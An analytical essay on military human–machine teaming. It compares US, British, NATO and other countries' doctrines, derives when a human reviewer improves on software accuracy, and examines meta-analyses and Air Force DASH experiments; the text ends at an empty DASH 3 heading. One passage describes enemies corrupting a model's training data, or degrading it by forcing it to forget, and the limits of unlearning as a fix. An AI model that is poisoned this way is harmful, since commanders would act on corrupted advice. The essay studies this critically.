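A hypothetical example shows why this could matter more than a better model. An enemy drone starts using a new radio frequency. A ship records the signal in 1 day but needs 6 to send the data ashore. Security staff take 10 days to clear the data, analysts take 4 to design new jamming, and testing and delivery take 9, for a total of 30 days. A model that halves the analysts' time reduces the total to 28 days. Software that cuts the security check to 1 day reduces it to 21, which allows eight complete cycles in a 180-day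 war instead of six. The Navy plans to have automated security marking by March 2027.

Another weakness of the measure is that a useless update counts as much as a good one delivered on the same day. If each of the eight quick changes lets the ship stop 1 more drone in 100, and each of six slower ones lets it stop 2 more, then by the end of the war the slower navy stops 12 more drones in 100 and the faster one only 8 more. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, says the Navy also judges projects by cost and operational effectiveness, which should help. He also hopes to shrink the OODA loop to "infinitesimally small numbers", which would leave no time for human judgment.

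The Navy wrote that in a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy". This is close to the institutional argument that a force with weaker crews but quicker updates eventually catches up. Most of the Navy's deadlines fit that argument too. By the end of 2026 it wants to have an AI War Council, which would approve in advance the changes to data-sharing and AI rules needed in wartime. By late 2029 it wants twice as many qualified data scientists and AI engineers, as DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports. That target covers people who build and maintain software rather than sailors who can tell when it is wrong, although the strategy also promises wider AI training.

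Hung Cao, the acting navy secretary, called speed "the decisive variable". The strategy repeats Hegseth's judgement about imperfect alignment almost word for word, in a passage that, according to The Decoder, is about treating approvals and risk assessments as if the country were already at war. One rule for every use is hard to defend, because a mistake by software that forecasts demand for spare parts leaves the Navy with the wrong parts in store, while a mistake by an agent that recommends targets may kill people. For the targeting agent, a month of further tests may be worth the delay.

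Both texts therefore put adoption ahead of better algorithms and better teams. Hegseth also demanded the newest models, while the Navy also sought to fix the organisation around them. Neither text rejects teaming, but its supporters would still have reason to worry, because an official who must report deployment speed every month will find it easier to install a model than to show that a crew uses it well.

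### The rule on human judgement

The rule for weapons remains looser than public debate often assumes. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires an "appropriate" level of human judgement, which depends on the weapon and its use. According to Siegel, a weapon must also complete an engagement within its commander's intentions or stop and request human input, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls.

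Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons covered by the review rules before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require another review. A weapon whose model changed every month could therefore be under review much of the time, so the 30-day goal suits planning software far better than weapons. The directive exempts some defences against fast or massed attack from this senior review if an operator supervises them. The missile defence in the ship example would probably qualify for this exemption.

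The Pentagon had until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. The 2023 text still applies unless a new version has appeared without publicity. That is possible, because the Pentagon quietly revised its joint targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future ones as those "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

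The passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting, so it reads more like a concept than like doctrine. It defines the relationship by who starts an action, so a machine could take the initiative while a person remained part of the team. The same publication warns against relying on AI without human oversight, and says in an appendix that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is a stronger promise than the directive contains, though the department decides which decisions are critical.

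The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to make the rule more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft defence bill that the committee approved on 10 June would write the existing reviews and the phrase about appropriate judgement into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record why it chose a target. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would assign realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

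AI companies have also tried to set limits. Anthropic argued that its technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. But in his memorandum, Hegseth wanted models without company rules that restrict lawful military use, and ordered that contracts include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days. The administration then shut Anthropic out of government systems. OpenAI, which The Decoder says has similar red lines, reached an agreement that relies on contract terms and technical safeguards.

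### Trust in agents

Kendall, who had flown in the AI-controlled X-62A as secretary, told an audience in July 2026 to "let the AI do it" (Stassis 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). Serving officers and other experts spoke more carefully that autumn. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reported a warning from the Air Force's main annual conference in September that the service must build trust in AI and also learn to fight enemy agents that are fast, reckless and under less oversight. These needs conflict, since airmen who take time to check their own agents may be slower than an enemy who does not. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, concluded that leaders and operators will need "new doctrine, training, and permissions" before they are comfortable with agents.

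Some commands build that familiarity through routine. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, begins every commander's update with a "data minute" on uses of generative AI or agents. Siegel presents the practice as a way to adopt AI quickly while leaving decisions to people.

Army Cyber Command has gone further. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that the command gives each AI agent the same work role as a person and trains the agent for that role. Staff watch the agents do routine tasks, and a board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. For now, he said, all the work is "safeguarded human-in-the-loop".

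That phrase means less supervision here than it does for weapons. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that the agents check in with the human team daily. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent does about three months of an officer's work between check-ins, and someone has to decide how much of it to read.

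## Britain since 2018 and other countries' doctrines

By May 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence had neither withdrawn nor rewritten the concept note in which it ranked the human–machine team above the algorithm. Its only change was a small editorial one, three days after it published the note in May 2018. The ministry does withdraw old concepts, such as its 2017 note *Future of Command and Control*. In September 2025 it listed the 2018 note among 14 publications that underpin its newest concept for command and control.

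The 2018 note is therefore still current, but few people in the ministry are clearly responsible for it. The centre that wrote it became Defence Futures in July 2024 and, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures*, was later reorganised into Defence Futures and Force Design. The 2025 concept does not repeat the sentence about the most effective team. The note's place on the concept's list also proves little, because the concept describes the ideas in the withdrawn 2017 note as still valid.

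### Performance, control and numbers

Since 2018, British officials have given three reasons for human–machine teaming, often together. The first is that the team fights better. The second is that law and ethics call for a person who decides and can answer for the result. The third is that machines let a force do more with fewer people.

These reasons conflict when the machine does better alone. The image analyst in the earlier example brought the score down from 90 to 85 when she worked with the software. A commander who cared only about performance would remove her, while one who needed someone to answer for each target would keep her and accept five more mistakes. A commander who was short of analysts would want to use less of her time. Suppose the software marks the 20 images it is least sure of, and 8 of its 10 errors are among them. She checks only those 20, still correcting half of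 the errors and overturning one in nine of the right answers. The score is

90 + 4 − 12/9 ≈ 93.

She has looked at 20 of the 100 images, and the result is better than she or the software could achieve alone. But this works only if the software can identify the images it is likely to get wrong, and nobody has checked the other 80, which contain two errors. The arrangement improves performance and requires fewer staff, but it reduces human control.

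### The British Army's robots

The British Army's 2022 draft approach to robotics and autonomous systems, subtitled *Generating Human-Machine Teams*, emphasised numbers and performance. The Army wanted robots to add combat power ("mass") and increase tempo while reducing the risk to soldiers. Small, cheap machines would become plentiful as the density of soldiers in close combat fell, with "metal before flesh" as the norm.

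The Army did not solve the problem of definition. Its glossary entry for "human-machine team" says that teaming "articulates the challenges and opportunities" of robots and AI, which is the ministry's description of what the 2018 note is about. The Army did explain how it expected teams to change as machines improved and soldiers came to trust them:

- In an enhanced team, soldiers add machines to an existing unit and control them as tools, which takes a lot of their attention.
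- In an integrated team, planners design the unit around both people and machines, and soldiers give the machines tasks.
- In a supervised team, the machines outperform people, and soldiers only supervise them.

Enhanced teams include soldiers because the machines cannot do the job without them. By the time teams are supervised, soldiers are there to "retain meaningful human control", in the Army's words, and most of the team's performance comes from the machines. The force with better algorithms should then usually win. The Army thus treated the advantage of good teamwork as temporary, much as it proved to be in chess.

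The Army used the history of the tank to support its claim that technology alone cannot transform warfare. British tanks shocked German soldiers in 1916 but only supported the infantry and did not win the war. In 1939 German commanders used tanks to fight in an entirely new way. The comparison spans 23 years, during which, as the Army acknowledged, tanks became faster and more reliable. France in 1940 is a fairer test, because the French had roughly as many tanks as the Germans, many of them better armoured, and still lost. Both examples support the institutional argument more than the argument for teams, because the difference lay in how armies organised and commanded their tanks rather than in how well each crew worked with its vehicle.

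The Army's other historical case supports the opposite conclusion. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used drones and long-range weapons to defeat Armenian forces that were better trained and held prepared positions. The Army warned that such equipment can quickly raise a force with old weapons to nearly the level of a modern one. Azerbaijan also benefited from a decade of Turkish and Israeli experience, so equipment was not its only advantage. But if a country can import experience along with drones, skill is too easy to copy for the argument for teams to hold.

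The Army also wrote that software, "not hardware", would increasingly be the source of competitive advantage. This does not contradict the 2018 note, because the Army was comparing software with vehicles, not people.

Its timetable called for a light brigade equipped with robots by 2025, brigades designed around them by 2030 and a whole division by 2035. These targets don't show what units have received, and the Army called the expected benefits illustrative until trials could measure them. It looked forward to junior commanders who had never fought without robots. Such commanders could struggle if an enemy jammed the machines. In a later paper on AI, the British Army (2023) aimed to be "AI-ready" by April 2024, with "human-centred AI" throughout the force.

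### Teaming by default

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) made human–machine teaming the "default approach" to adopting AI. The ministry gave ethical and legal reasons first, then the "multiplier effect" of combining human inventiveness with fast machine analysis. It reasoned that machines are good at doing things right, such as processing large data sets quickly, while people are good at doing the right things, such as weighing incomplete information in light of values like fairness.

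Teaming is the default for British projects, but the ministry allows exceptions. It set out a scale from machines that people operate directly to systems that make their own decisions within goals set by people, and wrote that the right level of oversight depends on the system, the mission and the circumstances.

The ministry said that a person should normally work with the software, but not whether better teams or better algorithms matter more. This leaves officials without guidance on whether to spend money on improving the software or training the person. Supporters of better algorithms, better teams or better institutions could all quote the strategy. The ministry wanted to develop and deploy new algorithms faster than Britain's adversaries, and cited a 2021 government paper's claim that fast and effective AI could decide future wars. But it also thought that fitting AI into existing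 systems might be harder than developing it, and ranked data second only to people in importance.

The ministry was more cautious than the Army about staff numbers. It refused to "simplistically assume" that AI reduces the need for staff, and it feared a severe shortage of AI specialists because companies also compete for them. A force that replaces soldiers with robots may need fewer people at the front but more engineers, who are harder to recruit.

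Some of the ministry's plans would directly improve teams. The ministry would explore a separate trade for military operators who work with AI, and would license some of them and retest them regularly, as with driving a vehicle. It also promised to test both the human and the technical parts of human–machine teams. The American buying criteria of 2026, which favour new and "objective" models, include nothing similar. However, a licence is useful only while the machine stays much the same, so an operator who qualified on one model might need a new test after every major update.

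The strategy describes several early uses of AI:

- In May 2021, on Exercise Spring Storm, soldiers from the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried planning software that analysed terrain and other information about their surroundings. The ministry reported that it took much less time than the human team and that the results were as good or better.
- Project Spotter finds objects in classified satellite images and watches places around the clock for changes, so that analysts know where to look first.
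- Project Wilton uses three boats to find sea mines. One controller sets the objective, and the boats share information and adjust the plan among themselves.

Like the comparison of software and planners in Las Vegas, the Spring Storm result does not show how well staff plan with the software. The ministry also gave no figures. Spotter divides the work much as in the example of the 20 doubtful images, so its value depends on whether it directs analysts to the right places. Wilton is the strongest case for teaming because all three reasons support it. The boats keep sailors away from the mines, one person can direct several boats, and there is usually time to check what the software has found when a mine is on the seabed. The boats were still in trials in 2022.

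### Decisions shared with a machine

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Command and control in the future* (2024) is a series of papers released unedited to introduce ideas for the ministry's next concept. In the fourth, published in May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle call the growing use of teamed decision-making "inevitable, necessary, and desirable", mainly because commanders now receive more data, and faster, than people can use.

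Walker and Smeddle place decisions on a scale from those people make alone to those machines make alone. Where a decision falls depends on the time available, the information, the law, the risk and how far people trust the machine. They write that trust grows as machines prove accurate, "inevitably leading to increased autonomy". The Army describes the same progression from tools to supervised machines. Trust should grow fastest where people can check the result. A driver who doubts her navigation system can check a street sign, but an officer often has no equivalent when software combines thousands of reports in a way that even its makers cannot explain.

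Walker and Smeddle's division of labour between people and machines is less convincing. They quote a 2002 article which holds that people are better at improvising and at induction, reasoning from examples to general rules, while machines are better at repetitive work and at deduction, reasoning from rules to particular cases. That suited the software of 2002, but machine learning, as Walker and Smeddle describe it, finds patterns in examples, which is induction. They also value commanders' intuition while holding that people, unlike machines, can explain their decisions. Intuition is often hard to explain, though, and a commander's account may be a justification she worked out afterwards.

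They are more persuasive about errors. In April 2024 the best public language model on one ranking still made up information 2.5% of the time. If errors were independent and that rate applied to staff work, the chance that a headquarters asking 100 questions would receive at least one invented answer would be

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

Newer models may do better, but Walker and Smeddle cite a theoretical argument that no language model can be entirely free of such errors. An enemy can cause more by corrupting the training data. Developers can retrain a model without the corrupted data, which is expensive, or use a cheaper method that makes it approximately "forget" that data but may leave some of the damage. An enemy might also make a model worse by causing it to forget too much. Walker and Smeddle consider these methods too uncertain for use where mistakes could kill people.

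All this supports having a person check the machine, but it does not show that the person would catch its errors. Walker and Smeddle note that people have well over a hundred recognised biases, and that a strict military hierarchy can encourage people to defer to authority. A junior officer may find it especially hard to challenge software that her commander trusts.

### The command concept of 2025

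The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) covers only the period to about 2030, because the ministry considers anything later too speculative. The ministry wants command and control to be integrated, networked, adaptable, resilient and "artificial intelligence-enabled", and discusses human–machine teaming mainly under the last of these. It wrote that a "primary challenge" is working out how to team the technology with people so that command as a whole improves.

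The concept's reasons for keeping people at the centre are performance, control, and resilience when technology fails. Resilience requires practice, so the ministry wants headquarters to rehearse regularly with poor communications and little data. These rehearsals would also help the young officers in the Army's plan who had never fought without robots.

The ministry proposes three uses for AI in a headquarters. One would assess how governments, armed groups and others are likely to react to events. Another would help planners identify the conditions they must achieve for a campaign to succeed. The third and most unusual, which the ministry calls "argumentation", would follow staff discussions, record the reasons for decisions and point out inconsistencies or relevant laws, sometimes by interrupting. Research by the government's defence laboratory suggested such tools were plausible, but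 the concept does not report that any headquarters uses them.

Argumentation software reverses the roles in the 2018 note, in which people were responsible for noticing when machines went wrong. In the new concept, the ministry also expects AI to protect commanders from faulty decisions and breaches of policy or law. A team whose partners check each other could catch more mistakes than one in which only the person checks. But the ministry expects AI to "drive conformity with strategy", and software that flags every departure from the plan could discourage the improvisation that the 2018 note described as a human strength.

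The concept also undermines part of the argument from speed. Most existing frameworks use the OODA loop, which the ministry considers suitable when causes and effects are fairly predictable. In complex situations, where nobody can know in advance how an opponent or a population will react, it recommends trying something small, watching the response and adjusting, and a faster machine cannot make a population respond sooner. The ministry still wants speed in targeting, where a "digital targeting web" would connect any sensor to any weapon and use AI to help identify targets. On this view, the argument for better algorithms is strongest in targeting and weakest in deciding what a campaign should achieve.

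It is less cautious about staff numbers than the 2022 strategy. It expects algorithms to replace some headquarters work and AI, in some cases, to "largely replace human effort". It also wants headquarters to be smaller and more dispersed because large ones are easy to find and strike. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 took a similar approach to the Army's fighting units. Crewed vehicles would provide 20% of their striking power, and reusable drones and expendable weapons would provide 40% each. Every crew would then have to direct a lot of uncrewed equipment.

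### Article 36 and the missing limit

None of these texts specifies how much a person must do before an attack. The British campaign group Article 36 had asked for this within weeks of the 2018 note. The ministry had previously defined an autonomous weapon partly as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) objected that no foreseeable weapon would meet that standard. The government could therefore promise not to develop autonomous weapons and still build machines that chose and attacked targets by themselves. A House of Lords committee had also asked the government to align its definition with those of other countries.

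Article 36 partly welcomed the 2018 note, because an annex on autonomy treats the old definition as only one way to use the word. According to the annex, autonomy in ethical and legal discussions implies moral agency, which no machine has. But the ministry thought it more useful to ask how far a machine can do a particular task, and how to balance its work against direct human control. Article 36 saw this as a subtle shift that made a more practical discussion possible. It wanted Britain to say what control people must keep when they identify targets and decide to use force against them at a particular place and time. It also wanted Britain to support negotiations on a treaty.

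The criticism applies to human–machine teaming as well as to the definition of weapons. An operator who starts a drone that selects its own targets forms a team with it, because they share a task. But she may know nothing about the people it attacks, so calling the two a team does not establish that she controls the drone.

Later British texts mostly discuss who is responsible. The Army promised that commanders would be "wholly accountable" and that every system would have a "safety catch". *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* states that nobody can delegate accountability for military effects to a machine. The 2025 concept calls relying solely on autonomous systems for military decisions an "unlikely (and unwanted)" legal outcome. These commitments identify who will answer for a bad strike but do not set the minimum that person must know or do beforehand,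 which Article 36 had asked for.

### NATO and other countries

NATO's 2021 AI strategy is mainly about control and cooperation. Its principles of responsible use require clear human responsibility, appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the strategy also promotes common standards and a network of test centres. These are useful to an alliance whose members buy different software, but they don't help members decide whether to invest in algorithms or in training. NATO's draft concept for command, which Britain used as a guide in 2025, lists technological adaptation alongside flexible command, shared understanding and resilience. The alliance has also bought software, including a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025.

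France and Germany treat human control as a limit on what machines may do. The French armed forces ministry's ethics committee advised in 2021 against fully autonomous lethal weapons, but accepted partly autonomous ones if commanders kept control of them. The parties that formed the German government that year rejected lethal weapons entirely outside human control. An armed force could respect either limit and still depend mostly on better algorithms.

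Numbers matter more to Australia because its army is small. The army's robotics strategy, published in 2018 and revised in 2022, presents human–machine teaming as a way to generate mass. The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet designed in Australia, first flew in 2021. It is meant to fly with crewed aircraft, which applies the same idea to air combat.

The fullest Israeli statement of the idea is a book, *The Human-Machine Team*, rather than doctrine. It was published in 2021 under the name Brigadier General Y.S., whom The Guardian later identified as Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals intelligence unit 8200. He argues that people cannot process enough information to find targets as fast as a war requires, and that approving targets is a second bottleneck. He wants machines to search the data and propose targets, while people and machines learn from each other and so achieve more than either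 could alone. He argues for this on grounds of performance, which he measures partly by the number of targets. But if machines propose targets faster, the approval bottleneck gets worse unless officers spend less time on each target, and then they contribute less to the team.

India's armed forces adopted a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in 2024. It covers reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. These are mostly qualities of the software, so a system could have them all and still help its operator very little.

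In 2023, Russia presented a United Nations group of experts with a concept for weapons that use AI. It accepted human responsibility for them but opposed a new treaty. Russia's best-known attempt at teaming is the S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton uncrewed jet that flew with a crewed Su-57 fighter in 2019. The UK Ministry of Defence repeated Russian claims that the Okhotnik has some AI and could enter service as soon as 2025, but those claims are weak evidence of what it can do.

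Of the texts in the table, only the 2018 British note explicitly ranks human–machine teaming above better algorithms. The last column gives the main reason for the stated priority.

| Country or body | Text | Date | Stated priority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK Ministry of Defence, concept note | 2018 | The most effective team | Performance |
| Britain | British Army, approach to robots | 2022 | Mass and tempo at lower risk | Numbers and performance |
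| Britain | UK Ministry of Defence, AI strategy | 2022 | Teaming by default | Control and performance |
| Britain | UK Ministry of Defence, command concept | 2025 | AI support with a person in overall control | Performance, control and resilience |
| NATO | AI strategy | 2021 | Responsible use and common standards | Control |
| France | Ethics committee's opinion | 2021 | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | Control |
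| Germany | Coalition agreement | 2021 | No lethal weapons entirely outside human control | Control |
| Australia | Army robotics strategy | 2018, revised 2022 | More mass from a small force | Numbers |
| Israel | *The Human-Machine Team* (a book, not doctrine) | 2021 | Faster discovery of targets | Performance |
| India | Framework for trustworthy AI | 2024 | Reliable and safe software | Control |
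| Russia | Concept for weapons that use AI | Presented 2023 | Human responsibility without a new treaty | Control |
| China | Defence white paper | 2019 | Informatized war, with intelligentized war to follow | Performance |
| United States | AI strategy memorandum | 2026 | Speed of adoption | Performance |

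## Whether a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two

Most governments that have adopted human–machine teaming have not said whether they expect a team to outperform its software alone. Whether it does depends on how good the software is and which of the software's answers the person changes.

### Correcting errors and spoiling right answers

Suppose a machine's answers are right with probability *A*. A reviewer sees each answer and may overrule it. She wrongly overrules a share *f* of the right answers and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones. The team's accuracy is then

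*A*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *A*)*c*.

The first term counts the right answers she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones she corrects. The team beats the machine if the total is greater than *A*, which simplifies to

*c* / *f* > *A* / (1 − *A*).

For the team to outperform the machine alone, the person must correct more of the machine's errors than she introduces. As the machine improves, she has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, so the share of wrong answers she corrects must rise steeply relative to the share of right answers she spoils.

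| Machine's accuracy alone | Ratio of *c* to *f* she must exceed | Errors she must correct if she spoils 5% of right answers | Right answers she can afford to spoil if she corrects half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 12% | 21% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | 5.6% |
| 97% | about 32 | no rate is enough | 1.5% |

A machine that is 97% accurate makes three errors in a hundred answers. A reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of the right answers adds almost five errors, so she lowers the score even if she corrects the original three.

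The image analyst in the earlier example corrected half of her software's errors and spoiled one in nine of its right answers, a ratio of 4.5. That would be more than enough if the software were right 70% of the time, but at 90% she needs twice that. After training, she spoiled 2 of the 90 right answers, which raised her ratio to 22.5. Even that would be too low for software that is right 97% of the time.

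The formula also gives the value of each kind of improvement. If the reviewer spoils one percentage point fewer of the right answers, the team gains *A* points. If she corrects one percentage point more of the errors, it gains 1 − *A* points. With 90% accurate software, these gains are 0.9 and 0.1 points, so teaching her when to leave the machine alone is worth nine times as much, point for point, as teaching her to find errors. But a force cannot simply order her to overrule less, because she would then correct fewer errors too.

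If the software becomes one point more accurate, the team gains 1 − *f* − *c* points. For the untrained analyst, the gain is about 0.39 points, because she would have corrected half of the errors that the new software avoids, and she wrongly overrides some of the right answers that it adds.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance lowers *c* and under-reliance raises *f*. Counting how often someone follows the machine does not measure either. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its recommendations. If they reject exactly the wrong ones, the team is always right. If they reject only right ones, the team is right a third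 of the time. To identify its weak operators, an armed force therefore has to check which answers they overruled, not just how often they overruled the software.

The remedy depends on the cause of the loss. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following advice too often or too seldom from the loss caused by being unable to tell good advice from bad. The untrained analyst scores 85 when she could score 90 by accepting every answer. Her superior could recover those five points by ordering her to do so, even if her skill stayed the same. To score above 90, she has to get better at recognising wrong answers.

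### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the reviewer sees them all, and that *f* and *c* stay the same when the software changes. The last assumption is the least realistic. Better software probably leaves errors that are harder to spot, and a reviewer who has come to trust it may look less closely. Both would lower *c*, although greater trust would also lower *f*.

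Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose software recommends strikes on lorries it identifies as missile launchers, and it is right 97% of the time. An officer rejects 5% of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones, which reduces the team's accuracy to about 94%. Suppose also that striking a civilian lorry does ten times as much harm as letting a launcher go. Without her, three wrong strikes in a hundred recommendations do 30 units of harm. With her, 1.5 wrong strikes do 15 units and about five missed launchers do another 5, for a total of 20, which is a third less.

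Dividing the work also changes the result. The untrained analyst did well when she checked only the 20 images where the software's confidence was lowest. The software was right on only 60% of those, so under the formula she needed a ratio of 1.5, and hers was 4.5.

People and machines can also do different parts of a task, so that neither reviews the other's work. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) suggests, based on the AlphaDogfight contest, that pilots could handle strategy while software does the manoeuvring. The formula cannot describe such a team, because the pilot has no single answer to accept or reject.

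### The experiments on people with AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers for experiments that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 papers, which described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and supplied 370 comparisons.

The experiments measured different things, from accuracy to the quality of written work. To combine their results, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A *g* of 0 means no difference, and 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium difference.

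People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time. But on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The combination did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creating, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea while the machine fills in the routine parts. In a headquarters, recognising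 a vehicle in an image involves choosing, while drafting a plan involves creating, so teaming may help planners more than image analysts.

The result depended even more on which partner was better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One of the experiments illustrates this clearly because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When participants had to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When they had to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

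The required ratio is about 2.7 in both tasks because the AI was equally accurate in both. In every hundred answers, people spoiled four more than they corrected with the hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled with the birds. Since the AI made 27 errors in every hundred bird answers, people must have corrected at least 17 of them, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

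A force probably gets the most from its people in tasks they still do better than its software. As the software improves, human reviewers are likely to make the results worse in more tasks, as eventually happened in chess. Training reviewers to be more selective about overruling the software can delay this, but the training has to achieve more with every new version.

The result applies mainly to systems in which the AI gives advice and a person makes the final choice, which were more than 95% of those studied. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and machines in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance with so few results.

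Comparing the team with the better partner is also a stricter test than a commander's choice requires. Researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, but a commander has to decide in advance whether to rely on her staff or the software, and she may choose the worse one. A team that scores slightly below the better partner may still score far above the worse one. In the hotel experiment, a manager who trusted people alone would have had 55% accuracy, compared with 69% for the team.

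### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were not generative AI, so language models might have changed the result. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this with AutoAnalysis in October 2026, using 420 papers that hardly overlapped with the earlier ones. Human–machine teams outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.35, or by 0.20 when eight experiments with unusual results were left out.

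The margins of error in the two reviews overlap, so the larger shortfall does not show that teams have become worse. It is, however, evidence against the hope that people would automatically work better with software they can talk to.

In the 2026 results, teams that divided the labour did better than other teams, whether measured against people alone or against the better partner alone. This supports the arrangement in which the analyst checks only doubtful images. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also tested many factors without correcting for the chance that one would look important by luck.

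Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 review had found no such effect. This need not contradict Ryseff's view that explanations increase deference without making teams more accurate. If the AI is better than the person, deferring to it more often will raise her score towards the AI's, even if she gets no better at spotting its errors. Her gain over working alone would grow, but the team would still not outperform the AI.

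The new figures warrant caution. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can mean that unsuccessful small studies were never published. The review also excludes work that has not been peer reviewed, so its experiments will usually have used older models than the ones the Pentagon now wants within 30 days of release. It also combines gains in speed, accuracy and quality on one scale, although a commander may need one much more than the others.

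### DASH 1 and DASH 2

The US Air Force designed its DASH experiments to measure human–machine teams, so they should be more relevant to war than studies of detecting fake hotel reviews. In the first, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with prototype software that four companies and an Air Force team had written for the event. They had to work out what they could and should do in each situation, such as strike an enemy unit or resupply a friendly one.

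In MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the work, said that the human–machine team's average decision time fell sevenfold. This result is for the team as a whole, but it covers only speed. The battle managers always worked without the software first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

Cannon also reported that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described the first result as an increase in the number of problems that people could handle with the tools. Cannon's figure compares the software with people working alone, so it does not show how many problems the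 two could handle together.

In DASH 2, held in July 2025, crews matched weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War, the software answered in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did and was about as accurate. Accounts of its speed vary. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel Ohlund said recommendations came 16 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference from Major General Robert Claude's figures of ten plans in about eight seconds for the software and three in about 16 minutes for people. Those waiting times differ only 120-fold, so much of the gap between 16 and 400 comes from counting plans.

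The number of options is a poor measure of how useful they were. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours. In practice she would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking matters far more than the number of solutions. The Air Force's published results do not include a score for the highest-ranked option alone.

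The errors in DASH 2 were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A reviewer would need to know both the weapon and the weather to notice the mistake. Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He added that the developers had only two weeks to write the code.

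A single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, according to Ohlund. This is the clearest evidence from DASH in favour of better algorithms. A reviewer who changed 5% of the software's right answers to wrong ones would have to correct 78% of its errors to raise accuracy from 70% to 90%. Few people in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed are likely to have done so well.

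But the result also supports the institutional argument. DefenseScoop's reporter saw developers sitting next to battle managers and revising the software with their help after 45-minute simulations. A person who notices that the software ignores cloud cover can correct one plan, or she can tell the developer, who may be able to fix the problem for every later plan. The formula counts only corrections to individual plans, so it undervalues people who help to improve the software.

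### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

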